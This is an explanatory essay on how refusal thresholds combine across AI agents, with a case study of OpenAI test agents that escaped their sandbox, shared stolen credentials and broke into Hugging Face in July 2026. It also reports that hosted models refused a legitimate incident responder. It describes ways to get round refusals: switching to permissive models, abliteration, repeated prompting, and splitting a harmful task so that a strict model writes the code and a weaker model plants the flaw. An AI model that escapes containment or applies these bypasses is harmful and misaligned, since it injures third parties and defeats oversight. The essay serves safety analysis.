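# Weakest-link safety among AI agents with unequal safety thresholds

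## Agents, thresholds and the ways they combine

An AI agent is a software system built around a language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly planning, acting through tools or messages, and observing the outcome. Each agent works for a person or an organisation, called its principal. As long as one agent serves one principal, that agent's refusals determine which dangerous requests fail. But agents of different principals have begun to deal with one another, and some accept requests that others refuse. In some arrangements, such a group is only as safe as its most permissive member, but in others it is not. Economists who studied shared goods described the basic difference decades before language models existed.

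### Agents and their principals

The definitions above follow *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. The framework adds a third term, "counterparty", for the agent on the other side of a dealing, which works for a different principal. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, uses "principal" for the agents themselves, but here it always means the person or organisation behind the agent.

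In a hotel booking, for example, a customer might ask a travel company's agent for a room. The travel agent finds one and asks a bank's payment agent to pay for it. The payment agent deals with the hotel's own agent (the merchant's agent), which takes the money and confirms the reservation. Each of the three organisations is the principal of one agent, and none of them controls the other two. This chain is an illustration, since few such systems run today. In consultations with industry in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely connect agents by design. The closest live cases use agents on only one side. Pactum, for instance, supplies agents that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, but people still negotiate for the suppliers.

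Agents inside a single organisation combine in a more familiar way. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a financial report that no single agent could produce. One agent fetches market news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, and a third runs the analysis. A fourth, the orchestrator, assigns these jobs to the others, called its sub-agents, and assembles the result.

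Suppose the hotel booking looks slightly wrong because the card is not in the guest's name and the customer wants any refund to go to another account. An agent's safety threshold is the level of estimated risk above which it will not act, so a strict agent has a low threshold and a permissive agent has a high one. Few agents hold this threshold as an explicit number, so observers have to infer it from what the agent accepts and refuses. The threshold also depends on more than the language model, because operators often surround the model with guardrails, software that checks inputs, outputs or actions against rules and can cause a refusal.

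A single number for an agent's safety threshold also hides how the threshold varies with the kind of request. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models gave more flat refusals on chemical risks, while Claude 4 Opus refused much more on biological ones. So "the most permissive agent" always means the most permissive for a given kind of request.

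### Why one agent accepts what another refuses

An agent estimates the risk from the information it has, and it acts when that estimate is at or below its threshold. Two agents can therefore differ in their information, in the risk they estimate from it, and in their thresholds.

Agents may have different policies. Two banks' payment agents may both put the chance of fraud at 10%, but one bank tolerates 2% and the other 15%. Agents may also judge risk with unequal skill, so that one estimates a 10% chance of fraud and the other 1% from the same details. Or they may have different information. An AI travel agent may have the whole conversation, in which the customer mentioned finding the card on a train, while the payment agent has only an amount, a card number and a field marked "authorised".

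All three cases look the same from outside, with one agent refusing and another complying, but they need different remedies. Lowering the threshold corrects a lax policy. It does little for an agent that estimates a 10% risk as 0.1%, because that agent will pass the request under almost any threshold, and it does nothing for an agent that never received the detail that reveals the risk.

There is some evidence that policy and judgement are separate inside a model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compared the internal states of Llama 2, an openly published model, with its behaviour. For many harmful instructions that the model accepted, the internal state still lay on the "harmful" side, and for harmless instructions that it refused, the state could lie on the "harmless" side. This is one older model, and an internal state is not a considered verdict, but the finding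 suggests that a model that accepts a harmful instruction may still have registered the danger.

Frequent refusal also does not indicate good judgement. Across 21 models, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found practically no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests. An agent can therefore be strict, in the sense that it refuses many requests, and still comply with a dangerous one.

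The third source of disagreement grows with the number of organisations involved. As Reid and colleagues point out, one organisation's logs and monitoring normally stop at its own boundary, and even a shared form may mislead, since a field such as "authorised" can mean different things to the sender and the receiver. In the hotel example, the travel company might mean that the customer clicked "confirm", while the bank might read that the cardholder consented, even though neither has lied. People can also exploit the gap between organisations by splitting a harmful task into parts that each look harmless.

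### Any agent, or every agent

Let the three agents have thresholds of 20% (travel), 2% (payment) and 5% (merchant), and let all three put the risk of the suspicious booking at 10%. The booking needs all of them. The travel agent would go ahead, but the payment agent will not, and the customer gets no room. When every agent must agree, the group carries through only what its strictest member accepts, so the system threshold (the highest-risk request that the agents together will carry to an effect) is the lowest of the individual ones:

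T(every) = min(20%, 2%, 5%) = 2%

The same customer then asks for a written guide to paying with another person's card. Suppose the agents also put this risk at 10%. Any one of them could write the guide alone. The payment and merchant agents refuse, but the travel agent complies, so the customer still gets the guide.

T(any) = max(20%, 2%, 5%) = 20%

An arrangement of the second kind is a weakest-link system, because its most permissive or least careful member sets its safety. The first kind is a strongest-link system, where the strictest member sets it. The two cases had the same agents and thresholds but different routes from request to effect, so it makes little sense to call a collection of agents "weakest-link" without saying what someone is asking it to do. Many networks combine both rules, with a free choice at one stage and a compulsory check at the next. The formula for those networks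 comes later, in the discussion of web browsers.

The two formulas assume that all the agents estimate the same risk. If their estimates vary, free choice is less safe than the thresholds alone would indicate. Suppose five agents share one threshold, and each has an independent 10% chance of badly underestimating a particular danger and accepting the request. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The group is about four times as likely to err as any one member, because a requester who can ask all five needs only the most optimistic estimate. If all five had to agree, the chance would be one in 100,000.

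### Weakest link, best shot and summation

The economic version of this distinction goes back to *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983). Economists had usually assumed a summation rule, under which the amount of a public good, such as a flood defence that protects payers and non-payers alike, is the sum of what the members of a community contribute. Hirshleifer added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount equals the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it equals the largest, as when any one person's effort might secure a single great prize.

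In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian (2004) applied the three rules to computer systems, whose reliability depends on the work of many programmers and administrators. His example is a city wall. If the wall's strength depends on the builders' combined labour, their efforts add up. The least effort counts if attackers will come over at the lowest point, and the greatest effort counts if there are several walls and only the highest matters.

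His model asks how much work each person will choose to do. Person *i* exerts effort *x*ᵢ at a cost of *c*ᵢ per unit and gains *v*ᵢ if the system works. The system works with probability P(F), where F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the efforts, so the person's expected payoff is

P(F) · *v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

When reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, or on the single greatest effort (the best-shot case), the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost supplies all the effort and the others free ride. When reliability depends on the minimum effort, anything beyond what the least willing member supplies is wasted, so nobody supplies more, and the person with the lowest ratio determines how reliable the system can be.

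These results concern effort, where more is safer. A higher threshold is less safe because it lets more danger through. The agent with the highest threshold is therefore the least strict, and the terms correspond as follows.

| Economists' form | Protection equals | Corresponding arrangement of agents | System threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | the lowest effort | the requester may pick any agent | the highest one (weakest-link system) |
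| Best shot | the highest effort | every agent must agree | the lowest one (strongest-link system) |
| Summation, or total effort | the sum of efforts | each agent's checks catch some further share of bad requests | no single agent sets it |

The terms "veto" and "chain" can be confusing here. Each of Hirshleifer's weakest-link contributors can veto the protection, since anyone can hold the total down by contributing little, whereas each member of a strongest-link system of agents can veto the harmful act. "Chain" usually suggests that the weakest link determines the strength of the whole, but when work must pass through every agent in a chain, the strictest agent determines how safe the chain is.

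Varian considers members who value the system equally but have different costs of effort. As more of them join, reliability rises under total effort but falls under the weakest link, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a very high cost of effort. The decline disappears when members are identical, so in this model group size lowers weakest-link reliability only by increasing the inequality among members.

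Hirshleifer showed that communities undersupply a good less severely under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and more severely under best shot. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments that supported the prediction that free riding is least under weakest link and greatest under best shot. Among agents, a strongest-link system gives the best protection for a given set of thresholds, but it also gives its members the most reason to stop checking. A travel company that knows the bank will screen every payment saves money by screening nothing. If the bank then loosens its own checks, few other checks remain to catch a bad payment.

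### Five agents and one harmful request

So far each agent has either accepted or refused. Real models are less consistent, and the same request can meet a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. Imagine five agents that refuse a certain harmful request with probability 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40. Someone sends it once to each, and the outcomes are independent. The chance that at least one agent complies is

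1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.40) ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. Without the fifth agent it is 1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95), about 8%. If the request succeeds only when all five comply, the chance is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.00000003

which is 3 in 100 million.

Under free choice, improving the fifth agent lowers the overall chance far more than improving the other four. If the four stricter agents never complied, the chance would fall only from 63% to 60%, whereas raising the fifth agent to its neighbour's 0.95 would lower it to about 12%. Under the rule of unanimity, the fifth agent has little effect. Even if it complied every time, the chance would rise only from 3 to 5 in 100 million, but lowering one of the strict agents from 0.99 to 0.40 would make the chance sixty times as large.

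These numbers are invented, but real models may differ even more. In *RefusalBench*, a preprint from the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 15 plainly harmful requests about protein design, five times each. Seven models refused all 75 times and an eighth refused 72 times, while Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once (1.3%). A user who is free to choose among these models can pick one that rarely refuses, and so doesn't need luck or repeated attempts.

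These rates call for caution because a program identified refusals by searching the opening of each reply for certain phrases, and a reply that contains no refusal may still be useless to someone who wants to do harm. The refusals of the four Anthropic models all came from a content filter in the service around the model. Their rates therefore measure how strict the product was as people reached it that month, which is the right thing to measure here, but the same model might behave differently when reached another way.

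### How far the agents are independent

The multiplications above hold only if the agents' lapses are independent. Tomašev and colleagues likewise expect their proposed layers of defence to be robust provided that the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated. This condition is doubtful for models with similar training.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an old software engineering experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem, and language models seem to do the same. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice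 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Pairs of more accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

The same study includes a case close to that of agents that must all fail together. Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market of up to 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With real models, about 20% of applicants were rejected by all 20 firms, compared with about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the rankings had been independent.

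Risk estimates are forecasts, and different models' forecasting errors are also correlated. Across 568 questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, where 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. Mixing suppliers does not solve this; *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families can overstate the real diversity. Developers also train many models on the outputs of a few leading ones, and Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, found that models with a common teacher share more weaknesses than their parent models do.

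None of these studies measured whether agents comply with the same harmful requests, so they can't be used to correct the five-agent calculation. The compliance rates still limit how far the answer could change. Under free choice, the chance that at least one agent complies must be between 60%, the fifth agent's own rate, and 68%, the sum of all five rates, so dependence of any kind moves the answer by only a few points. Under unanimity, the chance can be anything from zero to 1%, the compliance rate of the strictest agents. If one trick works on all five, the estimate rises from 3 in 100 million to 1 in 100, more than 300,000 times as high.

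Correlation thus undermines a strongest-link system and barely helps a weakest-link one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when models erred on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Yet at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Shared habits made the majority a poor safeguard, but there was nearly always an exception. The exception was useful on a legal test, but when someone takes a harmful request to several agents, the exception is the agent that complies.

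### Route, sight and harm

Which formula better fits a real case depends first on who chooses the route. If the person making the request can pick the agent, the highest threshold is the relevant one. If a bank, a platform or a law fixes the route, a strict agent on it can stop the request, provided there is no way around that agent. Weidener and colleagues observe that a researcher who selects a model to run a laboratory's software is in effect deciding about access, because a refusal at any step halts the whole process. People often treat this choice as a technical one.

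An agent applies its threshold to the risk it estimates from the information it receives. A very strict agent that receives only a card number and the word "authorised" may never have occasion to refuse. In this case, the strict agent's position matters as much as its policy. If the payment agent had seen the customer's remark about the train, its 2% threshold would have led it to refuse.

In Varian's model, people take care in proportion to what they themselves lose when the system fails. In the fraudulent booking, the bank may have to refund the cardholder and the hotel may lose a night's revenue, while the travel company keeps its commission, which helps explain a threshold of 20%. Where efforts add up, Varian finds that making the careless party pay works, and that the fine should fall on whoever can prevent failure most cheaply. Where the lowest effort determines the outcome, liability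 for every failure is generally not enough to produce the right level of care. The law then has to set a standard of due care and make those who fall short of it pay, and for AI agents somebody would first have to define that standard.

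## Hugging Face, July 2026: a refused user switches to a more permissive model

A real case of a user choosing freely among agents occurred in July 2026, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Leading US models refused to help its security team analyse the attack, so the team used a Chinese model instead.

### The break-in and the refusal

The intruders were agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the evaluation, ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out that month, and a highly capable research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber work to measure the models' full capabilities. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment,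 to contain them.

From 8 July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied the sandbox with software packages, and reached the public internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test. They found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online, shared them over an improvised message board, and used them together with flaws in the company's own systems. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the production workers that handle Hugging Face's datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the company later found the agents had reached no customer content except five datasets, apparently connected with tests of this kind.

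Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the attack log held more than 17,000 events. The security team wanted AI agents to reconstruct the timeline from this log, list the credentials the intruders had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried frontier models through their providers' commercial interfaces. But the requests contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' guardrails blocked them.

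The team then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. Z.ai publishes the model's parameters, so anyone can download and run it without a provider. Hugging Face ran it on its own machines, and an analysis that would usually take days took hours.

The disclosure did not name the models that had refused. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a longer account, published by Hugging Face on 27 July, identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". This partial refusal was enough to make the team switch models in the middle of an emergency.

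### Threshold arbitrage by a legitimate user

Threshold arbitrage is taking a request that one agent refuses to another that accepts it. The requester here was the victim of a crime, or of something very like one, and was trying to find out what had happened, although the term may suggest evading a rule for bad ends. With full information, even a strict agent would probably have judged the risk to be very low.

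Hugging Face says the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", since both may submit the same commands and malicious code. A policy change would not have solved this problem, because a provider that raised its threshold enough to accept the logs would also have accepted similar material from attackers.

Nothing in Hugging Face's account suggests that GLM-5.2 knew any more about who was asking, but tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) help to explain why it accepted the work anyway. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. It never refused in ten other tasks, which had no overtly malicious framing and each required it to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code into a working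 attack over as many as 300 turns.

The model's refusals thus seem to depend heavily on whether the requester states a bad purpose. Under that rule, the model helped Hugging Face, and it would also help an attacker who didn't state his aims. GLM-5.2 gave the right answer in this case, but not through better judgment than the models that refused. CAISI ran the model on its own servers, as Hugging Face did, so its results should apply reasonably well to this case.

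The refusal therefore changed which model did the work and where, without preventing it. The move had an advantage for Hugging Face, because the attack data and the credentials in it stayed on the company's own systems. But the refusing providers could no longer see the work. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, points out that monitoring, filtering and banning users all require control over access to the model. A provider that serves a doubtful request can watch what follows and cut the user off, but nobody can do this once the user has moved to a private copy of an open-weight model. This loss of control did no harm when the user was Hugging Face, but it would matter a good deal if the user were a criminal.

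The attack shows how much can depend on the guardrails around a model. According to a 22 July news report carried by CNA, GPT-5.6 Sol has protections designed to block cyber work, but the same model took part in breaking into a company when it ran without the public product's safeguards. OpenAI says in its report that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe.

### The same way out for attackers

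When Hugging Face wrote its disclosure, it did not know which model was behind the attack. It suggested either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight model. Both guesses were wrong, because the agents were running inside the model developer's own test. Only the defender is known to have switched models after a refusal, so the incident is not an example of an attacker doing so.

Still, an attacker could easily have taken the same route. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model from China, it occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. Someone with a copy of the model can also remove the refusals permanently. The most popular method, "abliteration", alters the model's parameters so that it can no longer refuse. CAISI treats its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on misuse because it measured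 only what a user can get by prompting.

Models altered in this way are easy to find, mainly on Hugging Face itself, the victim in this case. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported in May that the site listed over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. This count leaves out models whose safeguards people removed by other methods, but it may include many versions of the same model, some too small to be of much use to an attacker. The tenfold rise is better evidence of how common the practice has become than of how many dangerous models exist. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a study of 8,608 model repositories on the site, also found a growing number of models modified to bypass safeguards.

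Users do not need the hardware or skill to do this themselves. Gizmodo's *While AI industry frets over safeguards one company is building a model* describes a Palo Alto start-up, itself called Abliteration, that offers a version of Z.ai's later model GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards. The company advertises it for offensive cyber work that other models refuse.

A refused attacker can also save money by switching. AISI estimated that, at the prices developers advertised in July, a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens (the units of text providers charge for) cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the models did not get equally far in the attack.

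### What refusal buys

If every refused user could simply go elsewhere, refusing would achieve nothing. But a permissive agent is only an alternative if it can do the job. The formula for free choice therefore needs a condition about ability. Let each agent *i* have a threshold Tᵢ and an ability Cᵢ, and let a task have difficulty *d*. Then

T(*d*) = the highest Tᵢ among agents with Cᵢ ≥ *d*

Suppose a closed model, which users can reach only through its developer, has a threshold of 5%, and an open-weight model has a threshold of 40%. Both can analyse an attack log, but only the closed model can break into a well-defended network. The effective threshold for a user who can choose between them is therefore 40% for analysing the log and 5% for the break-in. Once a later open-weight model with the same 40% threshold can also do the break-in, the effective threshold for that task rises to 40%,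 even though the closed model's threshold hasn't changed.

Refusal by a strict model therefore delays a user until a permissive model can do the same task. In Hugging Face's case, GLM-5.2 was already good enough to do the analysis. Refusal can still block tasks that closed models have only recently learned to do. Permissive models eventually learn each of these tasks too, but if closed models keep improving, there will be newer and harder tasks for which refusal still works.

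AISI's July study is the most direct measurement of this delay for cyberattacks. The delay is the time between the release of a closed model and the later release of an open-weight model that matches it. AISI compared two open-weight models with closed ones on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking an encryption scheme. AISI also tested them in simulated attacks on whole networks. The main simulation, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

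| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, network attack | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| AISI, network attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | none (below Sonnet 4.5) | more than 7 months |

AISI summarises these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models it tested in 2025. The last row does not fit this summary well. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model of its time at cyber work, so V4-Pro's lag on that test must have been longer than seven months. The 4-to-7-month range mainly describes the better of the two open-weight models.

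AISI notes other limits to the estimate. It made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it may slightly underrate them. It had fewer network simulations than short tasks and treats the simulations as weaker evidence. When a model stalled partway through a simulated attack, AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the necessary cyber skill or lost track of a long task. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. The results apply only to cyber tasks, so they can't be used to estimate the benefit of refusal in other fields, such as biology.

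CAISI's own tests also placed GLM-5.2's cyber ability close to that of Opus 4.6, a model four months older. Measurements of newer models do not suggest that the gap has closed. Just before the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the parameters of its Kimi K3, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models. The security company Irregular reports more mixed results in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on its long attack scenarios. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 could do so by the summer, though the best closed models were still much more reliable over long operations. The research organisation Epoch AI has since measured GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber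 ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch's index differs from AISI's tests, so its higher figure does not prove that the gap has widened again.

A lag measured in months also doesn't show how much models improved in that time. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in ability it had ever seen, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the 4-to-7-month lag applied to these models, an open-weight model would match them between August and November. But AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

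Closed models have since improved again. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a harder simulated network, in which the designers had planted no route for an attacker. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both Astra models took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a run with GPT-6.2 Astra typically cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. Its caveats include that no security team was watching the network and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting point than AISI had intended. An open-weight model half a year behind would presumably fail at such a task, so for now, who can get it done would depend on the strict providers' safeguards.

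The value of the delay depends on how people use it. AISI calls it "preparation time" for defenders with access to the most capable closed systems, who can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get equally capable models without safeguards. Hugging Face lacked that access when it needed it, and OpenAI admitted the company to its trusted-access programme only after the attack. A guardrail that blocks both attackers and defenders still delays the attackers, but it wastes part of the delay because defenders cannot use the best models to prepare.

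### Whether open models help defenders or attackers more

Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, concluded that defenders everywhere need "more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones!", according to CNA. Nvidia, announcing an alliance for open security tools in late July, similarly argued that defenders who cannot inspect, adapt and run advanced AI on their own machines are constrained "at exactly the moment speed matters most" (quoted in Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions*). Members of the alliance and other companies, including OpenAI, signed an open letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told CNA that rules that hold back legitimate defenders put them at a disadvantage as long as attackers can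 still get capable models.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied on the same day as Nvidia's announcement. According to Help Net Security, he agreed that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good and said Anthropic had never called for a ban on them. But he rejected the letter's claim that open access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Where attackers have a strong inherent advantage, he thought open access was at least as likely to help them more, and he wanted rigorous testing before release to determine whether a given model raises the risk. AISI takes a position between the two, listing real benefits of open-weight models but calling the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" for those with dangerous capabilities.

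All of these companies have a commercial interest in their answers. Hugging Face hosts open models, Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. The incident supports the claim that a defender should have a capable model under its own control, which is narrower than Delangue's claim. Hugging Face's disclosure recommends having such a model, but adds that this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Rob T. Lee, who helped write a review of the incident for the Cloud Security Alliance, is more emphatic in a post for the training institute SANS. He advises companies to test an open-weight model before they need one, because a procedure for requesting exceptions from a provider is no substitute in an emergency.

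Whether open models favour attackers depends in part on which side's work needs the stronger model. In July 2026, GLM-5.2 was strong enough to analyse the attack but probably not to carry it out. It scored 21.4 on CAISI's test of turning known flaws into working attacks, compared with 40.7 for GPT-5.5, a predecessor of one of the models that broke in. At that level of ability, an open release may well have helped defenders more than attackers. This argument is weaker for later releases, because defenders can already get their logs analysed, while each stronger open-weight model puts more kinds of attack within the reach of anyone who downloads it. Stronger models would also help defenders find their own weaknesses, but this protects them only if they repair those weaknesses before someone else finds them.

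Testing before release, as Amodei proposes, could in principle show whether releasing each model would do more good than harm. It would protect against misuse only if every developer capable of building such a model accepted the result. If one company released its model anyway, all users would have a more permissive alternative, and nobody could recall the copies.

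## A task split between a strict model and a permissive one

Hugging Face's team took its whole request to GLM-5.2, a more permissive model, which worked because that model could do all of the analysis. A user whose task is too hard for any permissive model can try splitting it between models. In many harmful tasks, the difficult part is harmless, so a strict, capable model has no reason to refuse it. The harmful part is easy enough for a weaker, permissive model to do.

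Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that refusals cannot guarantee safety, because a user can build some harmful results out of one model's harmless answers. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) extended this argument to several models in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, and gave an early systematic demonstration that two models together can complete tasks that neither completes alone.

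### The vulnerable-code study

The main experiment involved writing programs with deliberate security flaws, which an attacker might slip into a public software project to exploit later. It paired each of 100 programming questions at the level of an advanced course with three possible vulnerabilities, for a total of 300 tasks. An attempt succeeded only if the program did its ordinary job and contained the specified flaw.

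Jones and colleagues tested all 15 pairings of three frontier models (Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) with five weaker, open-weight models (Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B). In each pair, the frontier model wrote an ordinary program from a prompt that mentioned no flaw, and the weaker model then altered that program.

In one baseline, each model did the whole task alone in a single step. In the other, it did both steps itself, because dividing a task might help even without a second model. GPT-4, which was not being tested, judged the results. The table gives success rates in per cent, with a standard deviation of at most three percentage points.

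| Weaker model | Alone, one step | Alone, two steps | With Haiku | With Sonnet | With Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 39.0 | 39.3 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 17.0 | 42.0 | 40.0 | 49.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 16.3 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 31.3 |

Opus and Sonnet never succeeded alone, and Haiku alone had a success rate of 3% at best. The largest gain came from combining Opus with Llama 2 70B, which together succeeded on 43% of the tasks.

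The refusal rates help explain this gain. Opus refused every request for a flawed program. Llama 2 70B refused 46% of the tasks when it had to do everything at once, but only 3% when it altered a program it had already written. Yet its success rate rose only from 2.0% to 3.3% between these two baselines, because it usually could not write a good enough program even when it did not refuse. When the two models were combined, Opus supplied that program.

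Other pairs gained much less. Mistral 7B succeeded on 24% of the tasks alone and 50% with Opus. Mixtral rose only from 25% to 31% with Opus, and did no better with Haiku than alone. The 43% is therefore an atypical result, the most striking of 15.

Jones and colleagues expect such misuse to grow as both models in a pair improve, but their evidence for the effect of a better frontier model is modest. Replacing Haiku with Opus added about four points, which could be chance, when the weaker model was Llama 2 70B, and about eight when it was Mistral 7B. The choice of weaker model made a much larger difference.

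The researchers name two main limitations: they used GPT-4 as the judge, and the questions were artificial, written by Claude 3 Opus. Expert judges would have cost too much for 12,000 programs, and even some of the researchers struggled to assess the code without help from a language model. They argue that a jump from 3% to 43% is too large for these weaknesses to overturn. This argument is convincing for Llama 2 70B, but less so for Mixtral's six-point gain. They also made little effort to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, so a good jailbreak of one model might have beaten the combination on some tasks.

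Writing flawed code is also unusually easy to divide into a harmless part and a harmful one. A second experiment used 130 hacking tasks with no obvious division, and the weaker model had to propose harmless related work for the frontier model. The best pair, Mixtral with Opus, succeeded on 22% of these tasks, compared with 11% for Mixtral alone. This gain was much smaller than in the most favourable case.

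### Less safe than the most permissive member

A user who could use only Opus or only Llama 2 70B would have succeeded about 3% of the time, which was Llama's better result alone. Combining them made the user succeed about 13 times as often. "Weakest link" therefore understates the danger, because the pair was much less safe than either model alone.

The earlier formula for free choice does not cover this case, because it assumes that one agent with enough ability and a high enough threshold does the whole task. If the user can divide the task into parts, with difficulty *d*ₖ and apparent risk *r*ₖ for part *k*, the condition is weaker:

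for every part *k*, some agent *i* has Cᵢ ≥ *d*ₖ and Tᵢ ≥ *r*ₖ

Different agents can meet the condition for different parts of a task. Suppose a strict model has an ability of 9 on a ten-point scale and a threshold of 5%, while a permissive model has an ability of 4 and a threshold of 40%.

| | Difficulty | Apparent risk | Strict model | Permissive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task | 8 | 30% | refuses | fails |
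| Harmless part | 8 | 1% | completes it | fails |
| Harmful part | 3 | 30% | refuses | completes it |

Neither model can complete the whole task, but each completes one part. In the worst case, the two together are as dangerous as a single model with an ability of 9 and a threshold of 40%, although nobody has released such a model. Refusal still blocks a task if the harmful part is too hard for the permissive model and nobody can divide that part further.

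The strict model stays within its threshold because the part it receives carries an apparent risk of only 1%. To block that part, its provider would have to set the threshold below 1%, which would also turn away everyone who wants an ordinary program. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned frontier model could enable harm without ever producing a harmful output.

Strictness in the weaker model helps. When paired with Opus, Llama 2 13B succeeded 4% of the time, and the smaller Llama 2 7B succeeded 10% of the time. Jones and colleagues suggest that refusals explain the difference, since the 13B model refused 84% of the requests to alter Opus's programs and the 7B model refused only 45%. But the provider of the strict model doesn't control how often other models refuse, and a user who finds one weak model too strict can try another.

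### Newer pairs

All of these models are long superseded, but newer ones show the same effect. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) used 50 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. GPT-5 alone answered only 1.3% of them correctly, because it refused nearly all. Together with a small open-weight model that scored close to chance by itself, it reached 45% to 51%.

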